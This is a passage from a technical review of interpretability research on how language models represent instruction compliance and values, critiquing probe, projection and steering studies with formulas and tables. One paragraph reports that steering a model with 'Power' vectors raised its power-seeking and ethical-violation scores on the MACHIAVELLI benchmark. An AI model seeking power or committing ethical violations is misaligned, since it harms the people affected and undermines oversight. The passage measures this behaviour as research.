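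He and colleagues conclude that a single concept cannot represent an instruction. That is true of concepts in the autoencoder's dictionary, but the experiment can't show how many directions the model uses, because the sum in the formula is itself one vector. At their default setting, that vector is the same for every prompt. They also note that an autoencoder can split one direction in the model among many features.

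*Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) uses a balanced set of instructions in six categories to identify neurons and experts that respond to particular categories in LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models. Experts are found only in the mixture-of-experts models among these, where a layer has several alternative MLP blocks (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. The paper also examines how general each component is and how fine-tuning changed it. It reports that the components have both general and unique functions and are critical to carrying out instructions. However, "general" means at most general across the six categories, and the paper acknowledges this small set as a limitation. It also leaves open how to use the components to improve compliance. Zhao, Cao and colleagues attempt this in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*,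 for instructions embedded in complex stories. Their method chooses which neurons to edit using only the words of the instruction, without labelled examples.

### One probe for nine tasks

Rocchetti and Ferrara's study, the most direct test of a general signal, used nine tasks: hitting a character count or a word count, writing JSON, including or excluding a word, and writing text with a given topic, sentiment, toxicity or level of formality. They trained specialist probes, each to tell correct from incorrect responses on one task, and a general probe to do so on all nine. The table gives accuracies averaged over all layers, token positions and types of probe.

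| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General probe | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Mean of the nine specialists | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Best specialist | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weakest specialist (topic) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara write that the general probe consistently does worse than the specialists. On these averages, it is worse on most tasks, but it beats the topic specialist in all three models and the sentiment specialist in Llama. The gap is clearer in the best layers, where the general probe never reaches the specialists' peak accuracy.

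How much this tells us about a general signal depends on the responses. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set from four language models and from existing sources, such as news articles and film reviews. They ran each model over the finished text instead of having it write responses for the experiment. According to their appendix, each incorrect response is a correct response to a different version of the same request. For example, a good 20-word sentence serves as a wrong answer to a prompt that asks for 5 words.

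For some tasks this is a clever design. Take sentiment, and let $p$ be 1 if the prompt asks for a positive review and −1 if it asks for a negative one. Let $t$ be the actual sentiment of the response in the same way. The response complies when $pt = 1$. A linear probe that had access only to $p$ and $t$ would compute

$$s = \alpha p + \beta t + b$$

The average of $s$ is $b$ both for the two compliant combinations, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and for the two non-compliant ones, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. No choice of weights can therefore put both compliant cases above a threshold and both non-compliant cases below it. A linear probe can solve the task only if the model has already computed whether the request and the text match.

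In Llama, a probe trained on topic reached accuracies of 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and term exclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute this to related skills, but Llama more likely represents "this text matches the request" in a similar way for topic and sentiment. If the sentiment data are balanced as described, a text's sentiment alone doesn't help predict whether it complies with the request. Most other transfers were weak, so the shared representation, if it exists, covers only some tasks.

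For other tasks the design may leave shortcuts. In the inclusion task, a wrong answer to "use the word dog" can be a sentence with "cat", so correct and incorrect responses both contain a word from the study's list. In the exclusion task, an incorrect response has to contain the forbidden word, while a correct one need not contain any word from the list. A probe could do quite well just by checking for words like "dog" or "smoker", whatever the prompt forbids. (The list also includes "the" and "is", for which this works less well.)

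Such a shortcut could explain why exclusion and inclusion look so different despite being nearly identical skills. Exclusion probes averaged 0.82 in Llama, and exclusion was among the tasks that passed 0.9 within the first layers, whereas inclusion probes averaged 0.75 and peaked later. Specialist probes that rely on shortcuts would also outperform a general probe and fail to transfer, even if the model had a perfectly general signal. The JSON task is also unclear, because the paper's example of a failure is malformed JSON, but the swapping rule would produce valid JSON about the wrong thing, such as a vehicle instead of an animal.

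### Removing what a probe reads

Rocchetti and Ferrara also used iterative null-space projection, a method from 2020 by Ravfogel and colleagues, to test whether tasks depend on the same information. Like Elazar and colleagues, they fitted a linear probe, removed its direction and repeated both steps on what was left, until accuracy on test data fell below 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. If the probes' weight vectors $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then

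$$P_{\text{row}} = \sum_i w_i w_i^{\top}, \qquad P_{\text{null}} = I - P_{\text{row}}$$

Multiplying an activation by $P_{\text{row}}$ keeps only what the probes used, and multiplying it by $P_{\text{null}}$ keeps only the rest. To see whether topic depends on sentiment, the researcher applies the $P_{\text{null}}$ for sentiment to activations from the topic task and measures how far the accuracy of the topic probe falls:

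$$\text{drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}} - 0.5}$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 gives a drop of 0.5, and a fall to chance gives 1.

Most pairs of tasks were fairly independent, but topic in Llama depended on sentiment and term exclusion, and topic and word count in Gemma depended on several other tasks. Removing the information behind the general probe barely affected most of the specialist probes. If they had all relied on the direction that the general probe found, this should have made them fail.

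This is good evidence that most specialist probes don't depend on the information the general probe uses. Rocchetti and Ferrara also call the experiment causal, but it only changes stored activations and measures the effect on a probe. No model writes an answer with the information removed, so we can't tell whether the model needs it to comply. A probe that relies on words like "smoker" would still work after any compliance signal was removed.

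The best probes for different tasks also come from different layers, and Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that applying a projection from one layer to activations from another may add noise. If the model stores a common signal along one direction in layer 10 and along another in layer 25, removing the layer-10 direction from layer-25 activations will miss it. The asymmetry between tasks may also come partly from the number of directions removed. A task that needs many rounds removes more from each activation, which has only 896 dimensions in Qwen2.5 0.5B. Rocchetti and Ferrara do not compare their projections with the removal of the same number of random directions, a control that Elazar and colleagues used in their study.

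Rocchetti and Ferrara also tested whether the signals are specific to instructions. They measured how strongly activations project onto the probes' directions for each task, and compared the nine tasks with open-ended prompts such as "What a beautiful". In Llama, the open-ended prompts mostly gave low values, as expected of a signal for compliance. In Qwen, they often gave higher values than the tasks did. But the open-ended prompts also lacked the chat template, so in Llama the directions may partly track the template.

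### Planning and monitoring

Rocchetti and Ferrara also conclude that the model monitors compliance during generation, perhaps with a last check at the end, rather than planning it in advance. They tracked the probes' accuracy from the template tokens between the prompt and the response through to the token that ends the response. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 before the response, rose sharply once it began, settled between 0.85 and 0.95, and peaked at the final token.

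Their own data appendix undermines the first half of this. Since the incorrect responses are correct responses to other prompts, the same prompt appears with both kinds. The tokens before the response can attend only to the prompt, so for a prompt $q$ with a correct response $r_1$ and an incorrect response $r_2$, the activation $h$ at those tokens is the same:

$$h(q, r_1) = h(q, r_2) = h(q)$$

Before the response begins, the probe receives identical activations with opposite labels for correct and incorrect responses to the same prompt. If half of each prompt's responses are correct, no probe can exceed 0.5 accuracy. The model might be about to write a correct five-word sentence, but the label describes a sentence that another model wrote. An accuracy of 0.5 at this point therefore follows from the design and is not evidence about whether the model plans.

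These positions also lower the averages in the table of probe accuracies. If a third of the scores behind each average come from tokens before the response, removing them would raise the general probe's average in Llama from 0.72 to 0.83 and the specialists' mean from 0.76 to about 0.90. The gap would widen, so correcting the averages doesn't strengthen the case for a general signal.

The evidence for monitoring has a related weakness, because the model was reading text rather than writing it. The probes show that its activations reflect whether the text so far matches the request, but the results would look the same whether the model uses this information to correct its own course or only represents it. The peak at the end could also occur without a final check. A four-word sentence and a twenty-word sentence can start with the same three words, so whether a response has the requested length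 is clear only when it ends.

To test for planning, researchers need labels from the model's own answers. Heo and colleagues used such labels, and their probe did predict success from the prompt. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trains linear probes to predict a model's success, using the template tokens after the prompt. Rocchetti and Ferrara's probes did no better than chance at these same positions. The 2026 paper measures success in general, not compliance with a constraint. It includes a baseline probe that receives only the prompt's word count, since long prompts may be harder.

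Accurately predicting whether a model will comply doesn't show that the model has planned its answer. A probe might predict failure for a sentence of exactly 200 characters because such requests usually fail, even if the activations contain no information about the coming answer. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing rewordings of one request, sampling many answers to each, and testing whether the activations before the answer predict which wording succeeds more often. To show that the model plans, they would also have to find something specific about the later answer in those activations, such as where a required word will appear, and show that changing the activations moves the word.

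Monitoring needs a different test. *PRISM* (2026) comes close with a task in which an interpreter model receives only activations from the tokens the target model generates and has to list the instructions the target was following. How much a correct list shows depends on the instructions. Recovering a request to answer in French would prove little, because the language of the answer already reveals it. But a ban on mentioning a competitor leaves almost no mark on a compliant answer, so if the interpreter could recover it, the model was probably keeping the instruction available as it wrote.

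### What would count as a general signal

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) proposes four conditions for constraints that a prompt implies but doesn't state. A linear probe must detect that the constraint applies, and it must be equally accurate on prompts where the constraint has been removed. The strength of the probe's output must predict how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a tempting shortcut. Copying activations from a prompt that states the constraint must correct wrong answers without changing the answers to prompts where no constraint applies.

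These conditions also apply to stated constraints, and a general signal would have to meet them for kinds of instruction that weren't used to find it. No candidate has done so. Heo and colleagues' direction predicts success and changes behaviour, but it doesn't transfer to new kinds of constraint. Stolfo and colleagues' vectors each change behaviour for only one constraint. Rocchetti and Ferrara's general probe covers nine tasks, but nobody has tested whether its direction affects a model's answers.

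The failure of a shared linear probe doesn't rule out a common direction for compliance. Suppose that when the task is to avoid a word, one coordinate is 3 for compliant answers and 1 for non-compliant ones, and when the task is to write JSON, it is 0 and −2. Compliance adds 2 in both tasks. A probe trained on the first task would put its threshold at 2, so it would label every JSON answer non-compliant and score 50% on that task. If the coordinate also affects the output, increasing it by 2 could fix failures in both tasks. A measure that only ranks answers within each task would detect the shared direction, but Rocchetti and Ferrara report accuracy, which depends on the threshold. This problem affects transfer between tasks more than it affects their general probe, which could learn a correction for each task if the activations reveal which task it is.

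A signal might also be nonlinear. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained small neural networks as probes, but the general probe still fell short when they averaged the linear and nonlinear results.

Transfer can also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. A probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements transferred weakly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instruction. When the prompt asked the model to assess truth, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the factual statements. Other probes still failed on harder statements. If compliance works in a similar way, a study could miss a shared direction because its prompts didn't lead the model to use it.

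A successful shared probe would need equally careful interpretation. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on five constraints in recipe writing and used a probe to recover information about them from the middle layers. But the paper warns that the probe may have detected the dish instead. Fine-tuning on the constraints also made the model worse at reporting them, so a model may use different information to obey a constraint than to state it.

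Behaviour offers some further evidence. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,000 writing prompts with up to 20 constraints each, and found that compliance varied with the type of constraint, the number of constraints and their position in the list. This is compatible with a general signal, since a model could have such a signal and still be bad at counting words. The paper also measures how often two constraints succeed together, which could be more informative. If one constraint succeeds in 80% of answers and another in 70%, and the two are independent, both should succeed in 56%. A common signal that is stronger in some answers than in others would make most pairs succeed together more often than independence predicts, even pairs as unrelated as JSON output and a positive tone. Purpura and colleagues report that some pairs help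 each other and others conflict, which points to effects specific to each pair. These effects could still hide a weak common signal. Testing for one would require comparing answers to the same task with equally long lists of constraints, because easy prompts also make constraints succeed together.

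## Separating a stated value from a learned one

A model can express a value without being told to, so a direction or neuron that strengthens the value could belong to the learned version, the stated one, or both. To find out which, researchers have to take the same measurements with and without a prompt that states the value. Earlier studies used only one of these conditions.

Most of this work relies on Schwartz's ten values. His theory defines each value by the goal it serves and sorts them into four groups:

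| Group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-Direction | Independent thought and action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success through competence, by society's standards |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
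| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of acts that might upset others or break norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature |

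The table follows the order of Schwartz's circle, so Universalism is also next to Self-Direction. Neighbouring values serve compatible goals.

### Earlier work under one condition

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, extracted value directions without value prompts. They had GPT-4o write short texts in which people act on a value, then trained a linear classifier to separate these from texts without that value. They used the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1, as the direction $v$.

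In their first attempt, the positive and negative texts differed in topic as well as in value. For Security, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts, such as "digital" and "financial", were not among the 25 most frequent in the negative texts. A classifier could therefore tell the two sets apart by detecting mentions of computers and money instead of the value. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value in the same situation, which reduced the number of such words from 22 to 8.

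To steer a model, they add just enough of $v$ to an activation $e$ for the classifier, which has weights $w$ and constant $b$, to assign the value a chosen probability $P_0$:

$$e^{*} = e + \epsilon v, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - (w^{\top}e + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Steering leaves activations that already pass unchanged, and a separate detector switches it off for questions unrelated to the value. Without the detector, steering lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's score on four subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 0.476 to 0.272. With the detector, the score was 0.455. Three human labellers found that 79% to 87% of the steered answers prioritized the value, compared with 30% to 43% when a prompt told the model to play someone who holds it. Steering worked even when the prompt asked for a character who violates the value.

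But the vectors come from texts that GPT-4o wrote. They capture how Llama represents a passage about someone who acts on a value, which may differ from what happens inside Llama when it gives advice of its own.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, worked only with value prompts. Each prompt describes a person's outlook in the second person, tells the model to immerse itself in it, and asks about an everyday dilemma. For each neuron, they compared how often it was active under descriptions of a value and under descriptions of its opposite:

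$$\delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{value}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{opposite})$$

A neuron counted as supporting the value if $\delta$ was at least 3 percentage points, and as opposing it if $\delta$ was −3 points or lower. In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4% of neurons met either condition, most of them around layer 15 of 32. Amplifying the supporting neurons and suppressing the opposing ones produced average scores of 4.08 to 4.68 out of 5 across the four groups of values. Three older methods for choosing neurons reached 3.65 to 4.42, and editing random neurons had little effect.

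The descriptions avoid naming the value, but the formula for a neuron's activity adds up its activations over the whole input, including the description. A neuron that only detects talk of risk and travel could therefore count as a Stimulation neuron, even if it doesn't influence the answer.

### One procedure for both conditions

Han and colleagues applied the same procedure with and without a value prompt, having the models answer the same real user questions each time. For the runs with a value prompt, they drew at random from 500 prompts, which combine five templates with a hundred rewordings of each definition, so that no single phrase would dominate.

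GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers into a set $E$ that expresses the value and a set $U$ that does not. The value vector for a layer is the difference between the average activations of the two sets:

$$\bar{a}(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} a_t(r), \qquad v = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{r \in E}\bar{a}(r) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{r \in U}\bar{a}(r)$$

Here $a_t(r)$ is the residual stream at token $t$ of answer $r$. Each value has a learned-value vector $v_L$, computed from answers without a value prompt, and a stated-value vector $v_S$, computed from answers with one. Both sets of answers compared to compute $v_S$ have a value prompt, so any constant effect of including one cancels out. However, the answers in $U$ are also the ones that did not follow the prompt.

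To check whether averaging over whole answers made sense, Han and colleagues also built vectors from five tokens at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, the whole-answer vectors raised scores on a values questionnaire by 2.43 points for learned values and 2.84 for stated ones. Vectors from the first five tokens raised them by 2.10 and 2.29, and vectors from the middle five by only 0.13 and 0.81. Han and colleagues conclude that information about the value is spread across the answer. That fits Llama-3.1-8B, where only the whole-answer vectors worked well, better than it fits Qwen, where the first five tokens were enough to produce most of the effect.

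They also trained logistic-regression probes on the same activations. The probes separated the two sets well, with an F1 score of about 0.95, but steering along their weights in Qwen2.5-7B gained only 1.72 and 1.87 points. The direction that best identifies a value is evidently not the best one for producing it, which may also limit the classifier directions of Jin and colleagues.

The procedure is weaker because $E$ and $U$ can contain answers to different questions. In the study's example for Achievement, one set has an answer to "How can I increase my salary?" and the other has an answer about how to stop measuring one's worth by productivity. If questions about careers mostly end up in $E$, the Achievement vector will partly point towards careers. Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't remove this difference, but matched pairs like those of Jin and colleagues would reduce it.

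### Two ways to split the vectors

In Qwen2.5-7B, the learned and stated vectors for a value point in similar but not identical directions. Han and colleagues separate the overlap from the rest in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The steering experiments use the part of each vector that remains after projecting out the other's direction, as in ablation. The learned remainder is $v_{L \perp S}$, and the stated remainder is $v_{S \perp L}$.

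Suppose the stated vector is $v_S = (1, 0)$ and the learned vector is $v_L = (0.8, 0.6)$, so that both have length 1 and their cosine is 0.8. Removing the stated vector's direction from the learned one leaves $(0, 0.6)$, and removing the learned vector's direction from the stated one leaves $(0.36, -0.48)$. Both remainders have length 0.6. Each is at right angles to the vector whose direction was removed, but the cosine between the two remainders is −0.8, so a push along one is largely a push against the other.

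For their analysis of neurons, Han and colleagues instead use a singular value decomposition, which finds the axis along which the two vectors together extend furthest. They call this the shared axis. A second axis, at right angles to the first, captures the difference between the vectors. In the example, the shared axis is the bisector of the two vectors:

$$v_L = 0.949\, u_{\text{shared}} + 0.316\, u_{\text{diff}}, \qquad v_S = 0.949\, u_{\text{shared}} - 0.316\, u_{\text{diff}}$$

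If the vectors differ in length, the shared axis tilts towards the longer one. If the stated vector is twice as long, for example, the axis lies about 6 degrees from it and 31 degrees from the learned one, instead of 18 degrees from each. The decomposition's "shared" direction would then be close to the stated vector.

Han and colleagues call one end of the second axis unique to learned values and the other end unique to stated ones. Because these are opposite ends of one line, moving the residual stream towards the stated end also moves it away from the learned end. The axis therefore describes a contrast between learned and stated values rather than the two separate components the labels suggest.

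### Sorting neurons by angle

Each MLP neuron writes in a fixed direction, so the researchers can measure its angle to the shared and difference axes. They project each neuron's direction onto the plane of the two value vectors and keep the 15% of neurons with the longest projections. They then assign a neuron to the shared axis, or to one end of the difference axis, if its projection lies within 30 degrees of that axis or end. A neuron 45 degrees from the shared axis, for example, would belong to no group.

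If the neurons' directions were spread evenly around the plane, each of the three groups would contain a sixth of the selected neurons, and half would be unassigned. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shared group was larger than either unique group at every combination of thresholds the researchers tried. This supports the idea of a common core, but the rule uses only weights, so the groups may include neurons that write in the right direction but rarely activate when the model expresses the value.

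Han and colleagues therefore multiplied the activations of each group of neurons by 7. Questionnaire scores rose by 1.44 points with the shared neurons, 0.86 with those unique to stated values and 0.39 with those unique to learned values. The shared neurons may have had a larger effect partly because there were more of them.

To see what activates the neurons, the researchers collected the web excerpts that activated each one most strongly and had GPT-4o-mini describe what these had in common. Some shared neurons for Security responded to text about institutional risk, and some for Universalism responded to text about collective welfare. But only 5.0% to 8.7% of the selected neurons, depending on the threshold, had an identifiable connection with values. The rest are "value neurons" only because of the direction of their output.

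*Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) also classifies neurons by direction but uses a single direction for each value. It selects only the few neurons that point most strongly towards the value and the few that point most strongly away from it. This method may be enough to edit a value, but it can't show whether a neuron contributes more to the stated value or to the learned one.

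### Steering with whole vectors and remainders

The main steering test uses Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The model reads descriptions of people, such as someone who considers it important to be rich, and rates how similar it is to each on a six-point scale. In a free-form version, the model answers in its own words, and GPT-4o grades the answer from 0 to 10.

Han and colleagues extracted the vectors from English answers, multiplied them by 4 and added them at every token in one layer, usually between layers 12 and 15 of 28. The table shows the average gain for Qwen2.5-7B across ten values and five languages, with the lowest and highest gains for a single language in brackets.

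| Vector added | Questionnaire | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | +1.74 (1.29 to 2.13) | +0.98 (0.85 to 1.06) |
| Stated | +2.21 (1.49 to 2.71) | +1.04 (0.78 to 1.27) |
| Learned remainder | +0.47 (−0.58 to 1.28) | +0.48 (0.26 to 0.63) |
| Stated remainder | +1.62 (0.99 to 1.96) | +0.52 (0.20 to 0.67) |

Both whole vectors work in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean as well as English, so they capture more than English vocabulary. When the part they share is removed, the stated vector keeps about three-quarters of its effect on the questionnaire, and the learned vector keeps about a quarter. Han and colleagues infer that stated vectors contain additional information, which probably explains why they are stronger.

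In free-form answers, however, both vectors keep about half of their effect. In Chinese, the learned remainder gains 0.63 points and the stated remainder only 0.20. If the stated vector had a large, generally useful component of its own, we would expect to see its effect in Chinese too.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that the two vectors have equal length and cosine $c$, and that their effects on the score, $E$, simply add up. Then

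$$E(v_{S \perp L}) - E(v_{L \perp S}) = (1 + c)\,\bigl[E(v_S) - E(v_L)\bigr]$$

Removing the overlap shrinks the sum of the two vectors' effects to $1 - c$ of what it was, but widens the gap between those effects. On the questionnaire, the whole learned vector has an effect of 1.74 and the whole stated vector has an effect of 2.21. With $c = 0.8$, the formula predicts −0.03 for the learned remainder and 0.82 for the stated one. The learned remainder would appear useless, even though the whole learned vector is nearly 80% as strong as the stated one. If the whole vectors are about equally strong, as in Qwen's free-form answers, the remainders should be about equally strong too.

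The researchers used a strength of 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, and those results allow a rough check. The gaps below are averages over the same five languages.

| Model and format | Gap between whole vectors | Gap between remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questionnaire | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questionnaire | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, free-form | 0.06 | 0.04 |

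When the gap between the whole vectors is larger, the gap between the remainders is also larger, as the formula predicts. The asymmetry also persists in Llama's free-form answers, where the learned remainder gains 0.03 points and the stated one gains 0.35. The asymmetry therefore does not always disappear when a model answers freely.

On the questionnaire, the gap more than doubles in both models, which is more than the formula allows for any cosine below 1. Vectors of unequal length could explain this, and so could the prompt format, since two of the five templates resemble a survey. One is the role-play version with its score of 6 out of 6, and the other asks whether the respondent prioritises the value and supplies the answer "Strongly agree". The stated vectors may therefore include a tendency to agree with self-descriptions, which would raise scores more on a questionnaire than in open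 answers. To test this, one could check whether a Power vector also raises scores on items about unrelated values.

The stated Power vector had a cosine of 0.23 with a direction for altruism that other researchers had extracted with persona prompts. The learned Power vector had a cosine of only 0.03 with the same direction. Power has little to do with altruism, so this is a hint that vectors from prompted answers may share a component that isn't specific to any value.

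Some values were also harder to strengthen than others. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to a ceiling, because steering can't add much if a model already scores high on a value such as Benevolence. They report correlations between the original score and the gain of −0.66 for learned values and −0.74 for stated ones. A ceiling is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because the gain is the new score minus the original one. If the new scores varied as much as the original ones but were unrelated to them, the correlation would still be −0.71.

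### The circle in the shared axes

If the shared axes represent values, related values should have similar axes. Han and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B, two components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten shared axes, compared with about 22% for ten directions at right angles to one another. On a plot of these two components, values from the same group lay close together, but the ten difference axes showed no such pattern.

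If two components explain a high share of the variance, the axes lie close to a plane, but they may not form Schwartz's circle. The researchers therefore rotated and rescaled the points to match the circle as closely as possible, then scored the fit, with 1 being perfect.

| Model | Four groups, shared axes | Four groups, random directions | Ten values, shared axes | Ten values, random directions |
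|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.707 | 0.558 | 0.294 | 0.231 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.595 | 0.532 | 0.244 | 0.239 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.643 | 0.532 | 0.254 | 0.247 |

Four points are easy to fit, so even random directions score above 0.5. For the ten separate values, the shared axes in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B score practically no better than random directions. They beat shuffled labels, which score about 0.17 in all three models, so the order of the values isn't arbitrary. But only one model provides evidence for anything like the full circle.

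The circle may also come partly from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Without a value prompt, the models' answers can't depend on which value the researchers are studying. The ten learned vectors therefore differ only in how GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to act as an expert in Schwartz's theory, sorted the answers. If it often labels the same answers as both benevolent and universalist, those two vectors will be similar, regardless of how the model itself relates the two values.

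Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write texts for each value and found a partly similar structure in Llama-2-7b-chat. Values from the same group tended to have similar vectors, but so did Security and Self-Direction, which conflict in Schwartz's theory.

### Variety and vocabulary

Where the learned and stated vectors differ, Han and colleagues associate the learned ones with more varied answers. One of their measures, Distinct-2, is the number of different two-word sequences in the answers divided by the total number. The table gives Distinct-2 for steered answers to dilemmas in English.

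| Model | Learned | Stated | Learned remainder | Stated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.362 | 0.342 | 0.402 | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.391 | 0.342 | 0.402 | 0.396 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.319 | 0.395 | 0.369 |

The learned vectors score higher in all three models, although both whole vectors score 0.298 in Qwen2.5-7B when the measure is corrected for length. The large difference between the remainders occurs only in that model. A score as low as 0.203 might also mean that the stated remainder made the model repeat itself.

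Steering is not the only source of the difference. When Qwen2.5-7B answered without any steering, Distinct-2 was 0.439 without a value prompt and 0.418 with one, for answers of nearly equal length. (For the same answers, the study reports length-corrected scores of 0.887 and 0.313. Such a wide gap is hard to reconcile with the other figures and may be an error.)

To find which words each vector promotes, the researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. For Achievement, the learned vector promoted words such as "target", "data" and "project", while the stated vector promoted "success", "excellence" and "goals". They also measured how evenly each vector spreads its probability over the vocabulary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Learned vectors averaged 0.313 and stated ones 0.141. Among the top words for the part unique to the stated vectors, 20.2%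 were not English, compared with about 2% for the learned vectors. For Security, many of these were Chinese words for safety. The part unique to stated values therefore seems close to the name of the value, regardless of language.

The original prompts name the value, which could fully explain why their vectors differ from learned ones. Han and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that only describe behaviour, such as a person who seeks out difficult tasks and sets demanding goals. In this comparison, length-corrected diversity was 0.422 for learned vectors, 0.322 for vectors from the original prompts and 0.400 for vectors from the new ones. The new prompts closed almost four-fifths of the gap, though Han and colleagues call the recovery slight. The vectors' concentration on a few words hardly changed, scoring 0.141 with the original prompts and 0.159 with the new ones. Naming the value therefore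 seems to account for most of the lost variety in the answers but not for the vectors' narrow vocabulary.

The neuron descriptions are consistent with this. Neurons unique to learned Achievement responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, while those unique to stated Security responded to words such as "warning" and "threat". Han and colleagues conclude that learned values draw on the situations in which a value usually comes up. That may be right, but a vector that partly encodes topic would also favour "data" and "project", and the vector could encode topic if the answers in $E$ and $U$ respond to different questions. Using matched questions would show how much of the breadth remains.

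### Models, judges and questionnaires

The steering results hold up fairly well in Llama-3.1-8B, but only at moderate strength. When the researchers doubled the strength to 4, the stated vectors lowered the model's Chinese questionnaire scores by 1.71 points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, both vectors raised the English scores, by 0.80 (learned) and 0.65 (stated), but most of the scores in other languages fell. Han and colleagues also evaluated four more models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but their most detailed evidence comes from Qwen2.5-7B.

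The dilemma test compares steered and unsteered answers to 2,973 invented situations, and both kinds of vector usually made the target value more prominent. But GPT-4o-mini both sorted the answers that define the vectors and judged these comparisons, so a vector that captured its quirks would do well on the test. Other judges broadly confirmed the trends but agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini on individual comparisons, with a kappa of about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

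The multiple-choice questionnaire can be scored without a judge. But the researchers also used it to choose the best layer for each vector, so the measured gains are probably somewhat too high. It also measures how a model describes itself, which may not match the advice it gives.

The most independent evidence comes from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores power-seeking and ethical violations. Steering Qwen2.5-7B with the learned Power vector raised its power-seeking score by 6.6%, and steering with the stated one raised it by 11.3%. Both Benevolence vectors lowered the score by about 3%. Ethical violations also rose with the Power vectors and fell with the Benevolence vectors. This test covers only two of the ten values, but it shows that both kinds of vector can affect the model's choices as well as its self-descriptions.

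All of these results come from adding a vector or amplifying neurons, so they don't show what the model relies on when a prompt states a value. A more direct test would be to give a model the prompt "You value Stimulation", remove the learned-value vector while it answers, and measure how much of its preference for novelty remains. If most of the preference disappeared, and removing random directions reduced it less, the stated value would depend on the same mechanism as the learned one. If little changed, the prompt might work through a separate mechanism.

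## What a value prompt adds beyond the value itself

If a prompt such as "You value Stimulation" works partly through a mechanism of its own, some of that mechanism may be the same whichever value the prompt names. To look for it, Han and colleagues subtracted the learned-value vector from the stated-value vector for each of the ten values:

$$d_i = v_{S,i} - v_{L,i}$$

These ten differences have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.476, whereas unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have cosines close to 0. The direction of their mean accounts for 48% to 68% of their variance, a range that presumably covers different layers or models. We can call this direction the common prompted component.

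The second figure follows largely from the first. Suppose we scale the differences to length 1, call them $u_1, \ldots, u_{10}$, and write $c$ for their mean pairwise cosine. The squared length of their mean combines ten products of a vector with itself, which are all 1, and ninety products of two different vectors, which average $c$:

$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} u_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{10 + 90c}{100} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.476 \approx 0.53$$

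If all ten vectors make the same angle with their mean, each has 53% of its squared length along the mean's direction. If they were at right angles to one another, the share would be 10%. The variance figure is therefore not separate evidence of a common mechanism. On this estimate, nearly half of each difference varies from value to value, so prompts for Power and Benevolence each add something specific to that value as well as the common component.

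### Does it help with other instructions?

Han and colleagues hypothesise that the component is a general mechanism for complying with system prompts, which may work by weakening refusal or by suppressing features for alternative views. If so, it would be a candidate for the general compliance signal that researchers have not found with shared probes. To test the hypothesis, Han and colleagues added the mean difference vector to models working on tasks unrelated to values.

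One task was to translate English sentences from the GAMBIT dataset into Spanish or French. The sentences mention a person's occupation but not their gender. The model is told to refer to the person as a woman, for example, and the score is the share of translations with the requested grammatical gender. The other task was IFEval, the set of checkable constraints that Sun and colleagues also used.

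| Model | Steering strength | Gender marking | IFEval, overall | IFEval, format | IFEval, punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.46 | 0.303 | 0.529 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.45 | 0.152 | 0.344 | 0.530 |
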